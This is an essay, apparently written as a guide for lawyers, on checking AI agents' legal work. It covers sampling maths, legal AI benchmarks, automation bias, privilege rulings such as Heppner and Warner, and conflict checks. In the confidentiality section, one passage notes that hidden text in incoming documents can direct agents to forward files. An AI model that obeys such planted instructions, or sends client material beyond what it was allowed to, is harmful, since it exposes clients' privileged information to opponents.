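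As a rule of thumb, the ceiling on the error rate after a clean sample is 3 divided by the sample size. To show that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%, a lawyer needs about 3,000 clean contracts. If she cares only about this batch of 4,000, about 2,100 would be enough because the sample covers so much of the batch, though that is still more than half of it. These figures hold only if she notices every error in the sample. If she catches three in four, the ceiling for her sample of 60 rises from 195 contracts with errors to about 260.

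The result also holds only for the agent and the kind of contract she tested. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in June, her March sample came from a system she no longer uses. She may not know about the change, because, as Williams points out, a model's performance can shift while its version name stays the same. She can also infer little about leases, or about scanned contracts from the 1990s, from 60 clean supply contracts. Drawing a new sample of 60 from each batch after the agent has finished it is safer and not very expensive.

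The sample has to be random too. The first 60 contracts in a folder may share a template, and the opening pages of a brief are a poor guide to the rest. Restrepo and colleagues argue that an AI system can produce sound legal analysis and then start fabricating, so a lawyer who has found the first paragraphs accurate relaxes just as the errors begin. They base this on a simplified mathematical model and have no data on real briefs, but it is a good reason to check the end of a brief as carefully as the beginning.

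Sampling works best when documents are being sorted by relevance before a trial, and courts have accepted it there for more than a decade. According to Williams, it works because the set of documents is fixed, a lawyer can establish the right answer for each sampled document at a reasonable cost, and the legal standard tolerates some errors. Statistics can also be of some help with generated documents, though Williams thinks they cannot because each document is unique. A firm that files 500 briefs a year can estimate how often they contain a false quotation. But the estimate does not show whether a particular brief contains one, and no judge will excuse a false quotation because the firm's average is good.

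### How often agents get legal work right

Stanford researchers tested the AI research products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold to lawyers in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. Lawyers still often quote the study, which Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* summarises, but the products have changed so much since then that the figures are out of date.

More recent tests measure whether an agent can finish a whole piece of work. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 413 research questions on US law that 15 practising attorneys wrote and reviewed. Each question came with a list of points that a correct answer had to include, nine on average. The researchers, who work for the testing company Vals AI, gave the questions to 13 models released between February and June 2026. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, and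 had up to three hours per question. An answer passed only if it included every required point and its cited sources checked out.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most questions, at 42.9%, while the weakest model passed 12.6%. Yet Opus earned 85.4% of the available marks, so its failed answers were typically mostly right but lacked something the client needed. Across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most important points. Agents passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile conflicting authorities, against 29.9% of other questions, and they did much worse in family law than in health law. More searching and higher spending did not reliably produce better answers.

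The gap between nearly right and right is even wider for tasks that involve a client's files. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has built a benchmark in which agents produce legal work from a set of documents. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model completed 7.1% of the tasks in May 2026. By November 19, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a version of the same test, with 27.08%. Better models account for only part of the rise, because Harvey had removed 17 unsolvable requirements in the meantime and Vals AI had improved the software around the models.

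Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual requirements. At that rate, an agent would get everything right in only about 27% of tasks with 35 requirements. A lawyer who receives its work would therefore see a document that is almost entirely correct but, in roughly three cases out of four, contains at least one failure. She also cannot rely on a model's general reputation, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest general models, completed 16.25% and 5% of the tasks.

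These pass rates sound worse than they are, because nobody has tested human lawyers against the same standard. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), an easier test, gave lawyers and four AI products the same 200 research questions. Alexi reached 80% accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to an announcement by Alexi's maker on Business Wire. The four products, including ordinary ChatGPT, had similar scores. The lawyer who reviews an agent's research may therefore be less accurate than the agent. Her review can still be useful, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but her own sense of the law may not reveal the mistake.

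Results also depend on how well the questions fit the tool. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that when experienced public defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on, 66% of the answers had problems. Common failures included missing the nuances of the legal context.

### How many errors reviewers find

Benchmarks measure p, but there is much less research on d. One of the best sources on d is a study of human error. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year from companies that want a judgment against a debtor who never responded. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

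For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), trained law students re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, with three students on every case. They concluded that the court should have refused 4% of the judgments outright and reduced the amount in 10%, and that 32% had errors that the company requesting judgment should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Six cases are too few for a precise detection rate, but the court's qualified reviewers missed all six while doing the kind of checking that the rules on AI assume.

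The researchers then ran an experiment with 66 other law students, who had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Half worked alone. The others saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with links to the supporting passages in the file. The students working alone caught 8 of 11 cases that the court should have refused (73%) and 11 of 18 in which the company had asked for too much money (61%). Those with the AI caught 9 of 11 (82%) and 17 of 18 (94%).

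The students with AI were also about 26% faster on each requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students working alone had got right. They were in a similar position to a lawyer who reviews an agent's findings. The links probably helped a great deal, because a student could check a date by reading one highlighted line instead of searching a 55-page file.

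Even so, unaided reviewers who had a checklist and more than twice the court's usual time caught between 61% and 86% of defective cases, depending on the kind of defect. If the associate in the first example caught 73% of the bad citations instead of 90%, five would reach a judge instead of two.

Trials of legal drafting also show that human review misses some of an AI's mistakes, since errors remain in the finished work. For *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues assigned upper-level law students to complete six tasks with the legal research product Vincent AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students with Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. The students could have deleted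 these but did not always do so. Both tools are now old, so the finding about human behaviour will probably stay relevant longer than the finding about the software.

Another trial suggests that reviewers also struggle to protect work that was already good. In Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, about 100 law students wrote a legal memo, some using AI at the early stages, and then all of them used AI to revise it. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse, even though the students were free to reject the changes. However, those who had used AI early on also did better at the next stage, in which nobody was allowed to use it, so the trial does not support the view that AI simply dulls a lawyer's judgement.

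### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. The clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and count how many doctors follow them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

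A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that AI errors can mislead even trained reviewers, although bars and law firms put a lot of faith in training. All 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed a 20-hour course that included how to judge AI output critically, which is more AI training than most lawyers have had. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

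Effort also matters. In an experiment with 2,784 people labelling data, participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much legal software lets a lawyer approve a clause with one click, but a lawyer who disagrees has to rewrite it and perhaps explain why. Asking the AI to explain itself does not reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

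These experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it covered and none in four. Many of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in. Among experts doing something close to their normal job, the bias was much weaker or absent. A lawyer who could lose her licence also has more reason to check than someone paid by the task. But the doctors in the radiology and diagnosis trials were experts and still followed bad advice, so expertise reduces the bias without removing it. Those trials put no real patients at risk and had an unusually high rate of planted errors, so the effect in a law office is probably smaller, though unlikely to be zero.

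Evidence from lawyers and law students is thinner, but it suggests how their attention changes over time. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across invented citations said they checked more often. LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI* describes a University of Wollongong study of "verification drift", in which users who began cautiously came to trust polished answers too much. If people check harder after a bad experience and relax during a good run, reviewers will catch a smaller share of mistakes as agents improve, though the number they miss can still fall. An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, checked by someone who catches only half of its mistakes, would leave one bad citation in 2,000, which is better than the two in the original example, though that one would be more likely to surprise people.

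Giving physicians information about the reliability of an AI's advice improved their diagnoses in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in half of the advice. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from other families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A law firm could copy this quite easily, but the reviewer would not get the second opinion that the other models provided in the trial if a contract agent graded its own clauses.

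### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the way the human nearest an automated system takes the blame when it fails, while the system and the company behind it appear sound. A car's crumple zone, by contrast, protects the people inside. The Law Society's researchers applied Elish's phrase to lawyers.

The comparison is weak for invented cases and quotations. In *Farris*, Howe could have found the false quotations by opening three sources, so the blame was his.

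When an agent omits something, such as a controlling case it never found, nothing on the page points to the omission. As Williams notes, the only way to find the missing case is to do the research again. *Legal Research Bench* found that agents failed mostly because of missing elements. Agents therefore now tend to make the kind of mistake that a reviewer is least likely to notice by reading their work.

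The argument that the lawyer chose the tool and its limits also applies to the pace of review, since she also chose to have 4,000 contracts summarised by Friday. This argument is strong for a partner. A partner who has one associate approve 300 agent-reviewed contracts in an eight-hour day gives her 96 seconds for each, which largely determines how many errors she will miss. The argument is weak for the associate, or for a court lawyer with four minutes per case, because they do not set the pace. California's guidance does not accept a partner's orders as an excuse, which is sound but asks a lot of someone whose job depends on the partner.

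The reply also assumes that whoever chose the tool could have known how often it fails. Williams's complaint about missing evidence applies here too, and he adds that legal aid offices are supposed to measure their own error rates, though they have little time or money for it. Public leaderboards have weakened this objection since they began to cover legal work. A partner can now easily look up that the best agent completes about a quarter of Harvey's tasks without a failure. But the leaderboard doesn't give the failure rate of the product his firm bought on the kind of work his firm does. The firm has to run its own test to learn that, and a large firm has no good excuse for not doing so.

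### Checking without reading everything

At two minutes per citation, the associate would need about 67 hours to check all 2,000. Software can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues also tested AI agents as citation checkers, on 390 excerpts that contained five kinds of error, most of them planted in real briefs. An agent running on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%) but raised far fewer false alarms (76.1% of its flags were correct). Nearly all the agents caught most invented cases. Wrong page references were much harder to catch, partly because the official page numbers of many cases are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis. The GPT-5 agent caught only 52.8% of them.

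False alarms matter more in practice than in the test, because real briefs contain far fewer errors. At the rates in the test, Claude Code would flag about 13 of the firm's 20 bad citations and very roughly 125 good ones. If the associate opened only the flagged cases, she would finish in under five hours but miss about seven bad citations. If she checked all 2,000 citations herself, she would miss two bad ones on average. Using the agent as well would reduce that to less than one, provided that she and the agent tended to miss different errors.

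Each further check multiplies the number of surviving errors by its own miss rate only if the checks fail independently, and this condition is the main difficulty with using a second agent to check the first. Two agents running on the same model may misread the same clause in the same way, so the second should run on a model from another company.

It also helps to give the second agent something definite to look for. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three attorneys on 87.4% of the points. Agreement among the attorneys averaged 83.4%. But the model worked from a list of what a correct answer had to contain, and each question had taken about four hours of attorneys' time to prepare. A firm cannot afford that for every research memo, but it could for a contract review that it repeats a thousand times.

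Agents can also check their own drafts. In Harvey's tests, agents that reviewed and then revised their work had an average completion rate 1.5 percentage points higher, a sizeable difference given that the best model completed only 7.1% of tasks. Some of that difference may reflect better models, since Grupen and colleagues compared runs without randomly assigning which ones included review and revision.

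Logs are useful mainly for finding out what nobody has checked. Liu and colleagues examined why their GPT-5 agent had missed invented cases, mismatched names and false quotations. In 36.7% of the misses, it had used up its permitted steps before reaching the citation. In another 30.6%, it had failed in some other basic way, such as stopping early. An automatic record of which cases the agent opened would expose both problems, and the associate could check the cases it hadn't opened by hand.

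The last option is to read closely where a mistake would cost most and sample the rest. Suppose 300 of the 4,000 contracts are each worth more than $1 million. The lawyer reads all 300, then draws a random 300 from the other 3,700 and finds no errors in that sample. The upper limit on the error rate among the 3,700 is then about 1%, or 37 contracts, none of them among the largest. By reading 600 contracts, she learns much more than she would from the clean sample of 60.

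She should sort the contracts by something the agent does not decide, such as the payments in the accounting system. If the agent does the sorting, a contract it has misread can land in the pile that nobody reads. Money is an imperfect measure of stakes, though. The debt cases in Los Angeles are small and routine for the court, but a wrong judgment can cost someone part of their wages.

A firm that adopts any of these methods still won't know d unless it measures it. The medical researchers measured it by planting errors, and a law firm could do the same. It could put ten false quotations into drafts before review, record how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anything is filed. If the reviewers catch six, the firm can estimate that its review catches about 60% of such errors, and it should not tell a court or a client that a human check makes the work safe.

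## Confidentiality and legal privilege

Checking an agent's work does little to protect a client's confidential information, because the agent receives that information before it produces any work. Three separate rules cover this information, and a lawyer who uses an agent carelessly can lose the protection of one while keeping the others.

### Confidentiality, privilege and work product

Confidentiality is the broadest of the three. Model Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information relating to a client's representation unless the client gives informed consent, the representation implicitly authorizes the disclosure, or one of a few exceptions applies. Lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to that information. The duty covers information from any source and applies whether or not there is a court case.

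Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a client refuse to hand over a communication that a court or an opponent demands. It covers only confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Clients usually lose the privilege if they share the communication with an outsider.

The work product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares because of actual or expected litigation. An opponent who badly needs the facts in it can sometimes get them, but courts give a lawyer's own opinions stronger protection. Work product protection is harder to lose than privilege, since it normally survives disclosure to anyone except an adversary or someone likely to pass the material to one.

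Suppose a factory owner emails her lawyer that she skipped a safety inspection, and an injured worker sues. The email is privileged. The factory's inspection records are not, so the worker can demand them, but the lawyer's duty of confidentiality still bars her from showing them to a reporter. The lawyer's notes for questioning the inspector are work product. If the lawyer puts all three into an AI agent through a free consumer account, she may breach confidentiality with each one and lose the privilege in the email, but she probably keeps the protection for her notes.

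### Following a client's information through an agent

Suppose the lawyer has an agent answer the worker's request for documents. The agent searches the factory's files, picks out the documents the request covers, drafts a response and emails the plant manager about a missing record.

An AI agent's access to files depends on the account it uses. If it runs under a partner's login, it can probably open other clients' files, and anyone who can give it instructions may be able to see those files through it. A firm can guard against this by giving the agent its own account, with access only to the folders for the matter it is working on.

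Storing files on a firm's own computers doesn't keep them from the company that runs the model. Alan Tillman, who is representing himself in a trademark case that Airbnb brought in Kansas, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his hard drive and let Codex, OpenAI's agent software, work in the folder. A protective order, which limits what parties may do with each other's confidential documents, required him to certify certain safeguards before submitting any of those documents to an AI tool. He had not done so, and told Airbnb's lawyers that "Nothing has been uploaded". But while the software for this kind of agent runs on the user's machine, the model runs on the provider's computers, which receive the text of whatever the agent reads.

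On December 2, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access to the files amounted to submitting them (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's expenses for the sanctions motion. He had conceded that the program reviewed an expert report, so there is a little doubt about whether the ruling covers files that an agent could open but never does. Rule 1.6 did not apply to Tillman, who was not acting as anyone's lawyer, but lawyers often work under protective orders and use the same kind of software.

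The model provider sees the text next. Depending on the contract, its staff may read some of it to check for misuse, and the company may train later models on it. Courts can order the company to hand over what it has kept. The contract is the main safeguard. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado set minimum terms for any AI provider that receives the other side's confidential information, according to Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026). The contract must forbid the provider from storing or using the information to train its model, and must let the party delete it on request. The court accepted that this rules out most free and cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

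A Kansas court went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* and banned the use of public AI tools on everything the parties exchanged, confidential or not. It agreed with the defendants that deleting data after a public tool has processed it is "practically impossible". That is too sweeping, because a provider can delete a stored conversation, even though it cannot easily remove the conversation's influence from a model already trained on it.

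Subcontractors may also receive the information. The provider may rent its computers from a cloud company, and the agent may use other companies' services. If it searches the web for the names of the plant and the inspector, the search company learns that someone is interested in them. The *Morgan* terms let the provider pass information only to third parties that the service needs and that accept equally protective obligations. But those terms do not bind a search tool that the firm connected itself, so the firm needs a separate agreement covering the tool or should disconnect it.

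Copies of client information remain after the agent finishes. Its software keeps a log, the provider may keep another, and some agents have a memory, which is a set of notes they save and reread in later tasks. If matters share a memory, the agent can reveal one client's confidential information in another client's work, which is most serious when the two are opponents. The safeguards are a separate memory for each matter and a fixed limit on how long the provider keeps data. The limit is hard to verify. Tillman said he could erase his own folder but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Most law firms also cannot inspect the backups, though they can obtain a contractual promise of deletion.

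Sending messages is the most dangerous step because the recipient may be the opponent. If the agent attaches the owner's email about the skipped inspection to its response, the worker's lawyer may read it before anyone at the firm notices. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 preserves privilege after an inadvertent disclosure in a federal case if the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. A firm that let an agent send documents without approval would have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps. Incoming documents can also contain hidden text that instructs AI systems to forward files, and agents sometimes follow those instructions. Having a person approve everything before it leaves the firm protects against both problems, but only if that person opens the attachments.

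### California's definition of "reveal"

When a lawyer gives client information to an AI system, it is possible that no other person will ever read it, so it is unclear whether she has revealed it. The State Bar of California has proposed a comment to its version of Rule 1.6 that addresses this. Under the comment, "reveal" includes exposing confidential information to a technological system if that creates a substantial risk that the system or another of its users may access, retain or use the information in a way inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. The lawyer should consider:

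- the nature and operation of the technology, including whether it retains data or uses it for training;
- the security measures in place;
- whether unauthorised users or third parties may be able to access the information.

A California lawyer could therefore breach the rule even if nothing leaked. The word "exposing" also suits agents better than "uploading" would, since it covers giving an agent access to a folder. But the definition is partly circular, because it explains what the duty forbids by referring to uses "inconsistent with" the duty. A lawyer whose provider keeps data for 30 days and promises not to train on it cannot tell from the comment whether she has revealed anything. She probably has not, since lawyers have long stored client files with cloud companies on similar terms.

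The State Bar of California's non-binding 2026 guidance appears to set a lower threshold for requiring informed consent. Without that consent, lawyers must not put a client's confidential information into a generative AI product that "may present material risks" to confidentiality or security. They should read the product's terms of use and privacy policy, sometimes with help from a security expert, and should not rely on a vendor's general marketing assurances.

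The guidance also covers agents with standing access to a firm's email, document system, client files or calendars. Lawyers must limit and monitor that access, because a badly configured agent could carry information from one matter to another or expose privileged material. They must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review.

Both instructions make an agent much less useful. An agent that watches for contract renewals has to read every contract, so a firm that limits its access too tightly will miss renewals. A client's hearing date is client information, so a person apparently has to review scheduling emails too, even if the agent sends 200 a day. A sensible firm would approve a fixed template for these emails and read only the ones that depart from it. That is arguably enough review, but the guidance does not expressly allow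 it.

### Heppner and Warner

On February 10, 2026, two federal judges considered whether an opponent could obtain someone's conversations with a chatbot, and they reached opposite results.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was facing fraud charges in New York. After he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked for the reports, which he later shared with them. When the FBI searched his home, it found about 31 documents recording the conversations, and his lawyers claimed that they were privileged. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government from the bench and gave his reasons a week later (Rakoff, 2026, *United States v. Heppner*).

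Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three parts of the test for privilege:

1. They were not communications with a lawyer. In his view, privilege requires a trusting relationship with a human professional who has a licence and is subject to discipline.
2. They were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Claude's users had accepted, Anthropic could train on their conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
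3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving it. Rakoff thought this part was a closer call, because Heppner said he had wanted to prepare for talks with his lawyers.

The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. They were not work product either, because he had created them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

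Sohyon Warner represented herself in a Michigan discrimination suit against her former employer, Gilbarco, which demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. The magistrate judge denied the demand (Patti, 2026, *Warner v. Gilbarco*). He wrote that the company had asked too late and that the information was barely relevant, if at all. Even if it were relevant, it was protected as work product, which people without lawyers can also claim. He found that using ChatGPT did not waive this protection because AI programs are "tools, not persons", and nothing suggested that her material would reach an adversary.

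Much of the apparent conflict between the two rulings comes from the difference between privilege and work product. Warner had no lawyer when she used ChatGPT, so the order in her case did not concern privileged conversations with a lawyer. Sharing confidential information with a company that is not an adversary can waive privilege but not work product protection, so both judges could be right about waiver.

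Patti and Rakoff disagree about whose work the doctrine protects. Patti emphasised that the federal rule for civil cases refers to documents prepared by a party "or its representative", while Rakoff thinks the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Later courts have mostly followed Patti. In *Morgan*, the Colorado court protected a self-represented litigant's AI material but made him name the tool, since he seemed to have given it confidential information. In June a Texas judge protected an executive's ChatGPT conversations and expressly disagreed with *Heppner*, according to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT*. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party". A day later, Justice Fischer in New York also protected a litigant's use of AI, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.

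Fischer did not follow *Heppner* because it was a criminal case. The Colorado court made the same distinction, which is reasonable because the civil rule did not govern Heppner's documents. But Rakoff's reasoning is not limited to criminal cases. He also rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil decision from his own court that had protected a party's material without proof that a lawyer had directed the work. A civil litigant in New York's federal courts still cannot be sure which view her judge will take.

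Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that under it a defendant would lose privilege by using an AI translator to communicate. This objection is weak against the main holding, since Heppner was not using Claude to talk to his lawyer, but much stronger against a footnote in which Rakoff wrote that Heppner had waived privilege in anything his lawyers told him that he then shared with Claude and Anthropic. Taken literally, the footnote means that any client who pastes a lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot for a plain-language summary could lose privilege in that email.

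### AI use that a lawyer directs

Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might "arguably" have worked like a highly trained professional who acts as the lawyer's agent. He was referring to *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended privilege to an accountant who helped a law firm understand its client's affairs. Rakoff did not have to decide the question, because nobody had directed Heppner to use Claude. Courts do not seem to have decided it since, though an article in National Law Review presents the use of a business AI product by someone with a lawyer as the situation that matters most.

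A lawyer's direction alone would probably not be enough. The conversation must also be confidential, and a consumer policy like the one Heppner accepted would still be a problem. A business contract that forbids training and disclosure helps with confidentiality, but it does not turn an employee's questions into communications with a lawyer. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* makes this point about closed systems inside companies. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) suggests that companies set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers and have the lawyers oversee the chatbots' use. I doubt this will work if the arrangement exists only in a policy document. If a human resources manager asks the company's legal chatbot whether she can dismiss someone, and no lawyer sees the question or the answer, a court has little reason to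 treat the exchange as legal advice from counsel.

The lawyer who runs the agent herself is in the best position to protect the material. Her instructions and the agent's drafts are material that counsel prepared for litigation, so they should qualify as work product even on Rakoff's narrow view. For privileged emails in the file, she would argue that the provider is a necessary helper, like Kovel's accountant. That argument is good if the contract requires the provider to keep the information confidential, but poor if she used a free account.

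Testifying experts are an exception because the rules require them to disclose the basis for their opinions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case in Connecticut, an expert's research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents for the expert to review. Running the work in a dedicated business environment did not keep the prompts private. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge ruled in November 2026 that the prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinions. The foundation has until December 18 to hand them over, but nobody kept a complete record.

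### What the log gives away

The expert's missing prompts show why logs are useful, since a party without a complete record has to explain the gap when it answers such an order. After a leak, a log of which files the agent opened and where it sent them lets the firm warn the right clients. In *The AI question your firm's risk committee hasn't thought to ask*, Adhikari (2026) expects firms that can produce their records to be best placed when Australian courts test privilege over AI-assisted work. Claims to protection may also depend on records. The Texas judge read the executive's conversations privately before he protected them, and his ruling imposes transparency obligations on anyone who claims that protection, according to Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations*.

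Opponents also want the same records. In *Navigating Litigation Privilege Risk in the Age of AI* (2026), Herrick advises company lawyers to treat generative AI as "the new email" and expects parties to demand its inputs and outputs routinely. Bradbury reports in *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026) that The Washington Post had already found chat histories in 12 legal cases. An agent's log can be more damaging than email because it may contain discarded drafts and a frank list of the client's weaknesses, which a person could choose to leave out of an email. A lawyer who wants to prove that she checked every citation may have to show the court a log that also contains her strategy.

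Compliance departments face a greater risk of having to disclose an agent's records than litigators do. In the *Warner* order, Patti also refused to make Gilbarco hand over two internal investigation reports, because the company had prepared them in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business. By contrast, an agent that tests a company's payment controls every year does so in the ordinary course of business, usually without a lawyer. If its log shows that it graded an exception as serious and later downgraded it, a regulator or a shareholder who sues can probably demand the entry.

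Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, and a court can penalise it for destroying them, so deleting everything quickly is not safe. Before any dispute, though, the company can decide what to record and how long to keep it. A firm could have the provider delete its copies quickly and keep the log on the firm's own systems, where only people working on the matter can open it. It could also store the record of actions, such as files opened and messages sent, separately from the drafts and reasoning, so that it can produce one without the other. This separation will not always work, because a list of the 40 documents a lawyer's agent selected from 6,000 can itself reveal what the lawyer thinks the case is about.

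## Conflicts of interest and the checks for them

A law firm can betray a client by working for its opponent, even if it keeps the client's information safe. Lawyers therefore have to check for conflicts of interest before they take on a case, often when they know little more than a few names. An AI agent can do much of this checking, but it can also create new conflicts.

### The rules

Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.7, a lawyer has a conflict of interest if representing one current client would be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that her duties to someone else, or her own interests, will materially limit what she does for a client. Direct adversity counts even when the matters are unrelated, so a firm that prepares a retailer's tax returns cannot sue the retailer over a car accident unless both clients give informed consent, confirmed in writing.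 A lawyer cannot represent both sides of the same lawsuit, even with consent.

Former clients get less protection than current ones. Under Rule 1.9, a lawyer may act against a former client, but she needs that client's consent if the matter is the same as the earlier one or substantially related to it. She also may not use what she learned in the earlier work to the former client's disadvantage.

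Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023), one lawyer's conflict usually bars everyone else in the firm, so a firm of 500 lawyers has to check each new case against the clients of all 500. The main exception covers a lawyer who brings a conflict from a previous firm. Her new colleagues can take the case if they promptly screen her from it, give her no part of the fee and notify the former client in writing, though some states also require the former client's consent. Paralegals and secretaries do not pass their conflicts on to the firm, but the firm must ordinarily screen them from the case, according to a comment in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's published version of the rule.

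Rule 1.18 protects people who talk to a lawyer about hiring her, even if she never takes the case. She may not act against such a person in the same or a related matter if she learned something that could significantly harm them. Her firm may do so if both sides consent. Without consent, it can act only if she took reasonable measures to learn no more than she needed, and the firm screens her from the matter, gives her no share of the fee and notifies the person in writing.

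### A conflict check, step by step

Suppose a landlord asks a firm of 60 lawyers to evict a bakery that has stopped paying rent.

1. **Collect the names.** The firm needs the landlord, any co-owners, the bakery's legal name and anyone who guaranteed the rent. An agent can take these from the lease and ask for whatever is missing.
2. **Match them to the firm's clients.** The tenant is a small company, and a public register shows that a large food group owns it. The firm does the food group's tax work. An agent can do this step well, including the misspellings, trade names and subsidiaries that a simple name search misses.
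3. **Find adverse interests.** The eviction is plainly adverse to the bakery. Whether it is adverse to a client depends on whether the firm represents only the parent company or the whole group. An agent can find the engagement letter and quote the relevant clause, but a lawyer should decide what it means.
4. **Judge whether the conflict is material.** Even if the bakery is not a client, the firm's litigators might go easy on it to keep the food group's tax work. An agent can report how much the food group pays the firm. Only someone who knows the people involved can judge whether they would hold back.
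5. **Decline the case, obtain consent or set up a screen.** This is a lawyer's decision. Screening the tax partner would not be enough if the bakery counts as a client, because under the Model Rules a screen alone does not cure a conflict between two current clients.

The third step is harder in deals than in lawsuits. ICSC's *Count on Consent*, seminar material from a trade body for shopping centres, notes that it is almost always obvious who is adverse to whom in litigation, while in a negotiation the judgement is more subtle. Two companies forming a joint venture both want the deal to succeed, but their interests conflict on every clause about money.

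An agent can draft the consent letter for the fifth step in seconds, but the firm may not be allowed to send it. To give informed consent, the food group would have to learn that the landlord is planning an eviction, which is the landlord's confidential information. If she does not want the food group to know, the firm cannot ask and has to decline the case. An agent that emailed both companies as soon as it found the match would have warned the bakery's owner of the eviction. Some conflicts are also so severe that consent cannot cure them, according to a comment in the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10*.

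A conflict can also appear after the firm has taken the case. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.7* includes a comment about a lawyer who is suing a company when another of the lawyer's clients buys it. An agent could compare the firm's whole client list with takeover news every night, which no conflicts department has time to do by hand. In a dialogue for lawyers starting a firm, McIntyre advises keeping the conflicts system up to date and emailing all staff about each potential case, because someone may notice a conflict that the computer missed. For example, a secretary may remember that a partner's husband sits on the food group's board, which is probably not in any database.

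Firms cannot blame the agent if a conflict check fails. A comment to Rule 1.7 states that ignorance of a conflict is no excuse if it results from a failure to adopt reasonable procedures. The Orange County Bar Association's *The Art of Checking for Conflicts* (2025) notes that managing lawyers in California are themselves professionally responsible for setting up those procedures.

### 590 flags

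Suppose a firm uses an agent to check 10,000 intakes, 1% of which involve real conflicts. The agent catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other intakes.

| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags it | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Agent clears it | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
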